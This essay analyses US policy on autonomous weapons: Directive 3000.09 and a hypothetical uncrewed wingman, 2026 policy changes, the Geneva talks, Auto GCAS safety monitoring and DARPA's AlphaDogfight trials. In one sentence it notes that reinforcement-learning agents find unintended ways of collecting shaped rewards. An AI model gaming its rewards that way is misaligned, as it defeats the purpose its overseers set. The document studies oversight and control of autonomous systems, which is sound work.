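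The Department of Defense is more specific about testing. The service that develops a weapon must test it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it, and must look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that programmers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Later software changes need further tests to check that they haven't damaged a safety feature. In use, the weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator.

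The services must also teach operators what the system can't do, including when an enemy interferes with it. The Army failed to teach Patriot crews about the misclassification problem, which testers knew about.

The rules for the operator's interface also apply well to the Patriot cases. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. It must show the system's status, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The tactical director who ordered launchers to ready in April 2003, without realising that the batteries would then fire, needed this information. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision, so a display that clearly showed a pilot that a wingman would fire in four seconds would satisfy the interface rules.

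Directive 3000.09 applies different rules to semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is intended to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Operator-supervised weapons count as autonomous, so giving the operator a veto doesn't move a weapon into the category with milder rules.

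The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify contacts, suggest them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and guide the missile to its target.

A missile that locks on after launch is also semi-autonomous if its users' tactics maximize the probability that only selected targets are in view when its seeker switches on. This can still go wrong, as Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown illustrates.

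### Senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins around the time a preliminary design has passed review, and it must first be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the fielding decision, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

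The first review covers the design and the plans. Officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the second review, the developers must have demonstrated the interface and the training, tested the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that they can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Somebody must also be monitoring for changes in how and where people use the weapon. "Fielding" means operational use, so a service can fly tests and exercises before the second approval.

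Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Supervised weapons that protect staffed installations, or vehicles and aircraft with people on board, against attacks that are time-critical or arrive in overwhelming numbers.
- Supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

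The last three exemptions cover only attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment, and not attacks on people.

A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify for the second exemption when it defends a base against missiles. The exemption makes sense because when many missiles attack at once, operators have no time to decide on each one separately. But the exemption could also allow the kind of weapon that shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 to go into service without the review the Pentagon requires for other autonomous weapons. The ordinary rules on testing, interfaces and training would still apply.

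The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Outsiders can't tell how often reviews take place. The same Human Rights Watch paper quotes a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the process, and reports that a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons at a briefing in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming". The silence could mean that the services have built few such weapons, that they have treated them as exempt, or that the reviews are secret.

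The working group advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only if a service or agency asks. The organisation that wants the weapon therefore makes the first decision, although it must document its reasons if it claims an exemption.

### One wingman under different orders

Suppose a wingman can operate in three ways. It can ask a human to approve each shot, attack a group of targets that a human has named, or select its own targets within a box of airspace for a set period.

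If a human approves each shot, the wingman is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. This holds even if the software found the contact, identified it and recommended the shot, and the pilot had 19 seconds to think about it.

When a human assigns a group of targets, whether the weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on how the human defines the group. The directive accepts "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as a specific target group, but not a general class of targets or a type of aircraft. If a pilot assigns the wingman the four aircraft in the western formation, the pilot has selected the targets. The wingman remains semi-autonomous even if it decides which to attack first and when to fire, and fires several missiles without asking again. If the pilot instead tells it to attack every aircraft of a given type, the wingman is selecting the targets and is therefore an autonomous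 weapon.

Formations scatter once missiles are in the air. A radar loses one aircraft and picks up another on nearly the same bearing, and a friendly fighter may cross behind them. The F-15C crews of 1993 worked hard to sort out such confusion. If the wingman attaches the label "western formation" to the wrong aircraft, it will shoot at something that nobody selected. The wingman may still count as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on which targets the weapon is *intended* to engage. The directive would class the shot as an unintended engagement, which designers must make acceptably rare.

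In the third configuration, the wingman selects targets within its box, so it is clearly autonomous. It needs both approvals unless an exemption applies, and hunting for enemy aircraft is not an exempt use. The directive does not prohibit this configuration, but the US Air Force's promise that a human will decide on weapon release, if taken literally, rules it out.

| Orders to the wingman | Category | Senior review |
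|---|---|---|
| Ask before each shot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack a particular formation that the pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any aircraft of a given type | Autonomous | Yes |
| Attack hostile aircraft inside a box, whether or not a pilot can veto | Autonomous | Yes |
| Intercept missiles aimed at the crewed fighter, unless the pilot vetoes it | Autonomous, supervised | No |
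| Defend itself against enemy equipment, unless the pilot vetoes it | Autonomous, supervised | No |

These answers assume that the aircraft has only the one mode. A wingman that can do everything in the table needs the review even if its pilots never use the box, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only to weapons with no autonomous mode. The aircraft also needs a new review if the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change "substantially" from what the officials approved. Somebody has to decide which updates to the mission autonomy, the software that turns the pilot's tasking into tactics, are substantial.

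The self-defence exemption gives a wingman more latitude to protect itself than to protect a pilot. A wingman that protects a crewed fighter is exempt only if it is responding to a time-critical or saturation attack. Neither the text nor the flow chart sets this condition for protecting uncrewed vehicles. The Patriot cases suggest the rule should be stricter for protecting uncrewed aircraft, since waiting does less harm when no crew is aboard.

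The materiel condition may not narrow the exemption from senior review much. An incoming missile is clearly materiel, but the directive leaves the definition to a separate Pentagon dictionary and doesn't address crewed enemy fighters. If they count as materiel, a supervised wingman that never went through senior review could shoot one down to defend itself.

Both exemptions also rely on supervision, which depends on a working data link. The definition requires a design that lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires designers to limit the consequences, but it has no rule for a wingman that loses contact during an attack. A wingman that needs approval for each shot would hold its fire. One cleared to attack a named formation could continue within its orders. If the wingman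 was subject to a veto, nobody could veto its attack.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how the US armed forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. A new chapter on the future contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

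If the action is a missile shot that AI initiates while a human monitors it, the operation is supervised and the weapon is autonomous under Directive 3000.09. But "actions" in targeting could also mean moving a sensor or passing on a track, so the phrase by itself doesn't establish a plan for machines to fire. The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't exempt any weapon from review.

The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it does not provide. Asked about the changes, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing present practice, so the statement does not directly contradict the new chapter, which is about what may replace that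 practice.

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June. DefenseScoop reported that it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that to keep up with AI's changing capabilities. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the goals as faster adoption, systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", and clear lines of accountability. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the annual review is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A weapon ordered by a commander to patrol an area could respect the chain of command and still fire without anyone approving the shot, because it would be acting on that order.

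Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as largely endorsing autonomous weapons and urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would also require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" human judgment, whereas the directive requires only designs that allow it.

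The draft then gives the principle some content:

- Human operators can supervise the system, and intervene or terminate its action.
- Fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control.
- The people in control receive adequate monitoring data.
- The system keeps records of its target selection data and logic.

It would also write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could not abolish the review on its own, and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a wingman nearly fired at a friendly aircraft during an exercise, that would be the same sort of warning that Patriot's tests gave, and the repository would make the crews who fly with the wingman more likely to hear about it.

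A committee draft is not binding until Congress enacts it. The draft also gives the Pentagon's operational test office the job of making sure these systems work against adaptive enemies, even though the Pentagon's budget request in the same year cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Defense Secretary on 12 June about the risks of revising the directive quickly. He asked how the Pentagon would protect servicemembers and allies if a new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). In July, when people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update instead.

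The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by 2 December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. The Pentagon may have completed a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and plan to discuss acquisition powers for it with Congress. None of the deadlines she lists concerns the directive. Under the 2023 text, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies submit weapons for senior review. If the new command buys its own weapons, a revised directive will need to state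 who submits them.

### The watchdog's findings

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on 14 October that provides some evidence on whether officials follow the Pentagon's rules on AI. NPR covered it in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten projects included weapons and tools that identify targets, process surveillance or help with tactical decisions.

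Most of the officials had at least begun to apply the department's six responsible-AI tenets, which date from a 2021 memo. But four reported that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six officials had identified risks in using their projects operationally, though finding risks is as likely to reflect careful work as bad design.

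Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The tenets are also weaker than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, pointed out that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. Still, the answers about monitoring are worrying. If any of those three projects is an autonomous weapon, it will need a monitoring regime before officials can approve it for fielding under Directive 3000.09.

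The office that helps staff apply the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment".

### Geneva

A US directive doesn't bind other countries, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively injurious effects. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

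A group of government experts prepared a report for the treaty's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The report set out "elements for an instrument", which states could use as a basis for negotiations. In a joint statement before the conference, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots urged governments to negotiate a binding protocol within a year, with prohibitions on some autonomous weapons and regulations for the rest (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

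Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters.

The conference ended with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and will recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the agreement a weakened result.

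The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. It pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and to restrict all the others.

Under the Red Cross position, a wingman that attacks aircraft would mostly come under the restrictions, because it targets equipment, although there is often a person inside. The prohibition on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply, because an AI pilot that is useful in combat has to do things its opponent can't predict. Its own side needs to be able to predict which aircraft it will attack and where it will stop, but not every turn it makes. A treaty would have to distinguish unpredictable maneuvers from unpredictable target selection,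 or it could ban useful maneuvers and still permit bad target selection.

A government can oppose a binding treaty and still restrict autonomous weapons. The US, for example, already has a review process for them, though campaigners think it is too weak. But a domestic policy is much easier to change than a treaty, as the 90-day order showed, and other governments can't make the Pentagon follow it.

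### Judgment or control

The Pentagon's policy requires human judgment, while campaigners demand meaningful human control. The directive does not explain why it uses "judgment" rather than "control", but its provisions suggest a reasonable argument for doing so.

People can control a weapon without exercising any judgment about its use. The Patriot tactical director controlled the launchers but may not have known that he was starting an attack. A pilot who approves whatever a wingman recommends also has control in this narrow sense.

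A weapon under less direct control can also carry out a person's judgment better. When a missile's seeker corrects its course, the pilot has less control over the flight path, but the missile is more likely to hit the aircraft that the pilot chose. The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The test on this view is whether the weapon does what people decided, which is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. The right amount of human involvement also varies with the situation, and the word "appropriate" allows for this. For example, a ship under attack from 20 missiles needs faster defences than a wingman on a quiet patrol does.

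The directive also permits almost any other arrangement, because it doesn't set a minimum level of human judgment. An official who thinks a commander's briefing two hours before a shot is an appropriate level of judgment can approve a wingman on that basis.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army major and lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control as its guiding standard for AI in targeting. He first argues that officials should stop describing systems by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, because the answer depends on which tasks the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering, but on the loop if it includes only keeping a distance from the car ahead.

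DiNapoli's military example is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the US uncrewed wingman. In 2022 Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, described the pilot as "calling plays" for a formation of uncrewed aircraft. DiNapoli asks whether that puts the pilot in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop, though the pilot could be seen as on the loop.

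DiNapoli also complains that being "in the loop" requires no minimum quality of human involvement. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop as much as one who understands the situation. DiNapoli cites C-RAM, an Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The operator has very little time to certify the target, and a former operator described the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon.

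Focusing on the human in the loop also draws attention away from designers. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but safety investigators found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli therefore wants people to exercise control at several stages, including development and testing, as well as through the person at the controls.

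This is a good case against the concept of the loop, but much of it doesn't apply to Directive 3000.09, which doesn't use the concept. The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target, which is usually clearer. DiNapoli, for example, wonders how to classify a wingman that leaves its task to deal with an imminent threat to the crewed fighter. Under the directive, the wingman acts as an autonomous weapon if it selects that target itself, and it is exempt from senior review if a pilot supervises it and the threat is materiel.

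A defender of the current wording can also reply that a new name adds little, since DiNapoli holds that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in effect, though in a disjointed way. But if his standard would rule out weapons that the directive now permits, then the Pentagon doesn't already apply it.

The reply is stronger because DiNapoli counts control exercised at earlier stages. He cites James Baker's claim that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine, and sees it as close to his own view that people can exercise some control during development. But if writing the code were enough, every weapon would count as being under human control, which was Article 36's original objection to using the term "human control" alone.

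DiNapoli could fairly answer that "meaningful" at least rules out rubber-stamp approval, while it's unclear whether "appropriate" does. For a wingman, though, either word needs numerical requirements. The Senate draft keeps "judgment" and adds several things that advocates of human control have asked for, such as a means to intervene and data to act on. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft doesn't specify how many seconds a pilot must have to use them.

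## A machine that takes the controls: automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter that is seconds from hitting the ground, without waiting for the pilot's approval, and returns control once the danger has passed. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in late 2014 and later on the F-35. It has nothing to do with weapons, and it contains no machine learning (Hobbs and Li, 2023, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*). But psychologists have studied pilots' attitudes toward it for years, so it provides unusually good evidence on how pilots come to accept a machine that can overrule them.

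Automatic ground collision avoidance prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious after a hard turn. According to Air Force statistics in *Auto GCAS*, a page by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, these crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

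Engineers first tried warning pilots. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that warnings weren't enough because some were false alarms, pilots sometimes misread them or flew the wrong escape maneuver, and an unconscious pilot can't respond.

A flight over Arizona in May 2016 shows the last problem. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called out his altitude and then told him to pull up, while his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

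### From terrain map to recovery

The software repeats the first three of these steps continuously throughout the flight:

1. It takes the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation equipment and looks up the surrounding terrain in a digital map stored on board.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It compares that path with the terrain, plus a safety margin.
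4. If the recovery path is about to stop clearing the terrain, the software takes the controls.
5. It rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
6. It returns control to the pilot when the aircraft is clear.

The comparison uses the recovery path because a fighter's current course often leads into the ground. A pilot diving at a practice target is on such a course for most of the dive, so a system that reacted to the current course would interrupt every attack.

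Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of design run time assurance. A simple, well-understood program monitors a more complicated controller, which may be a human or an AI, and replaces its commands only when safety requires it. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish allowed states from safe ones. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't safe because the brakes can't stop it in time. For Auto GCAS, an aircraft is safe as long as the planned recovery, started now, would keep it above the terrain throughout.

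A simplified calculation shows how late that can be. If an aircraft at constant speed v dives at an angle δ and pulls up at n times the force of gravity, the height it loses before levelling out is

(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos δ)/(n − 1)].

At 250 m/s in a 45-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 450 metres of height during a 5 g pull. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 177 metres. Over flat ground, the recovery must therefore begin at about 630 metres, about three and a half seconds before impact. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it must begin at nearly 970 metres. No single trigger height would suit both dives, which helps explain why the designers measured how late a recovery began in seconds, whereas earlier efforts had used height above the ground.

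### Three requirements, in order

The designers ranked their requirements, as Lyons and colleagues report:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

Preventing collisions with the ground is the system's purpose, but it ranks last among the requirements. The second requirement rules out activating earlier to save a few more aircraft if that would also interrupt pilots who are flying normally. The design goal was to prevent up to 98 percent of the crashes in the historical record.

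A nuisance is an activation that a pilot finds unnecessary or premature. To find out where nuisance begins, test pilots flew toward terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They rated their anxiety each time, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The *nuisance budget* is the time between the point where a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point where the aircraft can still clear the ground.

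If the budget is 1.5 seconds (a figure chosen for illustration), the aircraft in the 45-degree dive above loses about 265 metres of height in that time. Errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path must all fit within that height, or the system will either activate needlessly and annoy the pilot or let the aircraft hit the ground.

Pilots also wanted the recovery to be aggressive. A gentler 3 g pull from the same dive would use about 870 metres, so it would have to start more than two seconds earlier, when many pilots would still be comfortable continuing the dive. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) expresses this idea as two conditions: the recovery must use the largest command allowed, and the aircraft, at its closest approach, must just reach the edge of the zone it has to stay out of.

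Pilots keep a good deal of authority. They can override Auto GCAS, switch it off, or add to a recovery already under way, as the Arizona student did when he regained consciousness and pulled harder. They can also start an automatic recovery themselves with a related function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System. Leaving Auto GCAS on is a form of what van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control, because the pilot accepts the takeover in advance.

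### How pilots came to trust it

Research on the system goes back to at least 1983, and pilots did not welcome it at first. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the air safety investigators' society ASASI, says that it "met fierce resistance from the pilot community". Joseph Lyons, the Air Force psychologist who led much of the trust research, said more mildly in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that pilots initially "did not really like" a technology that takes full control of their aircraft.

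The pilots who tested the system were the first to change their minds. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California for between 20 minutes and an hour each. The absence of false alarms mattered most to them, and they also trusted the system because they had seen it work repeatedly. They liked the recovery manoeuvre because they had learned it in training, and they liked the two arrow-shaped marks, or chevrons, on the head-up display that move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the system will act.

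Test pilots know far more about a new system than the squadron pilots who receive it. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a set of slides from the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises a study of about 500 operational F-16 pilots that ran from 2015 to 2018.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
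| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain of it. Some units flew with it off, and some pilots turned it off for formation flights. It helped if pilots had the technical information to see what had caused an error. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), based on the same first-year research, reports that pilots tended to blame faults on hardware and that activations did not damage the system's reputation.

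The turning point came in the second year with the Arizona save. The video from the student's head-up display spread through the squadrons and, by the third year, had become "kind of legendary". Pilots were also using the pilot-activated recovery in training, so they knew what an automatic one would feel like. A new kind of nuisance activation caused growing concern in the second year, but by the third year pilots understood the problem and a fix was on the way.

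These results are limited because Lyons describes the trust levels in words, without scores, and fewer pilots took part each year. The saves, the training and the improvements also happened over the same period, so the study can't establish how much each contributed to trust. But if the activation rate is the share of pilots who had experienced an activation, about two-thirds still hadn't by the third year. Most of them must have based their trust on practice, other pilots' stories and a video.

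That trust may be fragile. Hobbs and Li cite a pilot who thought a single mistake by the system would probably make pilots switch it off.

Pilots also seem to rely on it in ways the designers didn't intend. Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground. Ho and colleagues then found that the cue could change how pilots fly on operations. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire the gun at ground targets). This may well have made strafing safer, but the design assumed that pilots would fly just as they had before.

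### The record so far

In the most recent public count, the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin Israel's chief executive gave those figures on 2 December 2026, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Hobbs and Li of the Air Force Research Laboratory gave the same totals in 2023, so the public count has not risen for about three years. The laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 F-16s.

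The software has saved 12 aircraft in 12 years, or about one a year, in a fleet where more than 600 F-16s had it by 2016. Most squadrons will never have a save, which makes the video more important. The saves still preserve a lot of money as well as lives. Before the fifth save, Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, reported an analysis that put the return at $65 in preserved aircraft for each dollar spent.

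Other forces are now installing the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Taiwan's air force plans to equip all its F-16Vs before the end of 2028. Taiwanese lawmakers pressed for faster installation after a pilot disappeared off the east coast in January, although Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) notes that the air force thinks a computer failure may have caused the crash. Auto GCAS might not have saved the pilot in that case, because it also depends on working computers.

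Lockheed Martin and the US government have also developed a version that prevents collisions between aircraft, Auto ACAS, and one that combines the two, Auto ICAS. Avoiding another aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground because the other aircraft moves and because fighters fly close together on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. At 31 metres the wingman is within the rule, but it may be closing too fast to avoid a collision. A larger margin would be safer, but it would make the system trigger constantly in formation.

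The company has flight-tested both systems and projects that they will save 34 aircraft and 25 pilots over 15 years. These forecasts aren't comparable to Auto GCAS's record of 12 F-16s saved.

### What carries over to weapons

Auto GCAS can safely act without the pilot's approval because its designers know in advance that almost every pilot in a dive wants to avoid hitting the ground, whatever their orders. It therefore easily meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Terrain is also mapped and stationary, whereas a radar contact can move, may be an ally, and may no longer be a target after a change of orders or a ceasefire.

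Late activation works for ground collision avoidance because a pilot who does nothing three seconds before impact almost certainly needs help. It can't transfer to a decision to fire, because a pilot who hasn't acted three seconds before a missile launch may be unconscious, busy, undecided or assuming that the wingman will hold its fire.

The first requirement, "do no harm", transfers only in part, because a weapon exists to do harm. For a weapon, it would have to mean harming only the intended target, which depends on identification, the hardest part of the engagement. The ranking of the requirements is more useful. An air force could put protecting friendly aircraft and civilians first, leaving the pilot free to fight second, and destroying the target third, so that a wingman would hold its fire when in doubt.

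That would have worse consequences than it does in Auto GCAS. If Auto GCAS fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than in an aircraft without it, unless they were relying on it. A pilot who has planned an attack around a wingman's missiles may be in serious trouble if the wingman doesn't fire, so commanders will be tempted to reverse the order.

A safety filter that blocks shots would be closer to automatic ground collision avoidance. It could stop a launch if the target were outside the permitted airspace, or if an aircraft known to be friendly were in the missile's path. Engineers can write both conditions as limits on position and check them during flight, regardless of which software chose the shot, but they can't define "hostile" that way. Pilots would also want a limit on how often the filter wrongly blocks shots, because losing a shot in self-defence could get them killed.

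A display like the chevrons could also show how close a wingman is to requesting a shot, and on which target, so that the pilot could start considering the shot before the request arrived. Crews could rehearse the wingman's behaviour as F-16 pilots rehearsed the recovery.

A comparable test record would be much harder to build for a weapon that must avoid firing at friendly aircraft. Air Combat Command reports that testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If those recoveries were a fair sample of real use, testers could be 95 percent confident that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 560 recoveries (3 divided by 1,670). For a weapon, 1,670 encounters with friendly aircraft without a mistake would be far too few. Patriot fired at friendly aircraft about once in every 20,500 sorties, and that was unacceptable. To show even that rate per encounter with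 the same confidence, testers would need about 61,500 encounters without a mistake. Those encounters would also have to include opponents trying to cause mistakes, a problem that ground collision avoidance does not face.

Pilots in service may also not find out when the software is wrong. After a ground collision save, the pilot is alive and video shows the aircraft approaching the ground. After a missile hits an aircraft beyond visual range, the crew may never learn whether the identification was right, so a run of apparently successful shots could increase their trust without justifying it. Hobbs and Li separate safety, trust and ethics for this sort of reason, since people can trust a system whose use is neither safe nor ethical.

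## AI flying a fighter at close range: DARPA's Air Combat Evolution and the X-62A

Auto GCAS flies an F-16 for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot. In 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to find out whether pilots would let AI fly an entire dogfight, a close-range fight in which each aircraft tries to get into position to shoot the other.

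DARPA's *ACE*, a public summary of the programme, describes a future in which one pilot in a fighter directs several uncrewed aircraft. The pilot would work out the strategy, rank the targets and pick the weapons. AI would handle manoeuvres and engagement tactics in both the pilot's own aircraft and the uncrewed ones. Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* quotes Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who worked on the trust experiments, telling a conference that a pilot who switches the AI on is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm" and becomes a "fighter manager".

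The hypothesis is that a pilot who can trust AI with the dogfight can stop flying the aircraft and manage the battle. For that to work, the AI has to be good at dogfighting and safe in a real aircraft. Pilots also have to trust it about as much as it deserves, and do something useful with the attention they save.

### The AlphaDogfight contest

DARPA started with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition held in simulation, which the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University ran for it. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how eight teams built AI agents to fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one combat. In November 2019 and January 2020, the agents fought opponents that APL had built, which ranged from an aircraft flying straight and level to a simulated expert pilot. The agents fought each other in May 2020 and again in August, when the winner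 also fought a human pilot.

APL trained its best opponents by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns from rewards which ones work. The simulator ran much faster than real time, so an agent could get through a great many fights. Training went in a loop:

1. The newest agent fights older versions of itself, and meets the more skilled ones more often.
2. The training software estimates each version's skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent against them.
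3. When the newest agent wins often enough, the software adds a copy of it to the pool of opponents and makes the task a little harder.

The simulator gave a true score only at the end of a fight, which makes learning by trial and error slow. Developers can add smaller rewards along the way, such as one for getting behind the opponent, but agents then tend to find unintended ways of collecting them. APL instead started its agents on easier versions of the task. The agents learned without human examples, so there was no particular reason for their flying to resemble a person's.

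Johns Hopkins APL reported that on 20 August 2020 an AI agent built by Heron Systems, a small defence contractor in Maryland, beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the callsign "Banger" 5–0. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the two had been evenly matched, the AI would have won all five fights only about once in 32 contests. But five straight wins show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the AI would beat this pilot in more than about 55 percent of such fights, and it faced only one pilot.

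The conditions also favoured the AI. It received the state of the fight as numbers straight from the simulator. APL designed the pilot's virtual-reality headset to give him matching information, but he had to read it off more than a dozen gauges and symbols while flying. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, one of the other competitors, pointed out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality and that the outcome might have been different in a familiar setting. The simulator did spare the pilot the physical strain of hard turns, which would not have affected the AI.

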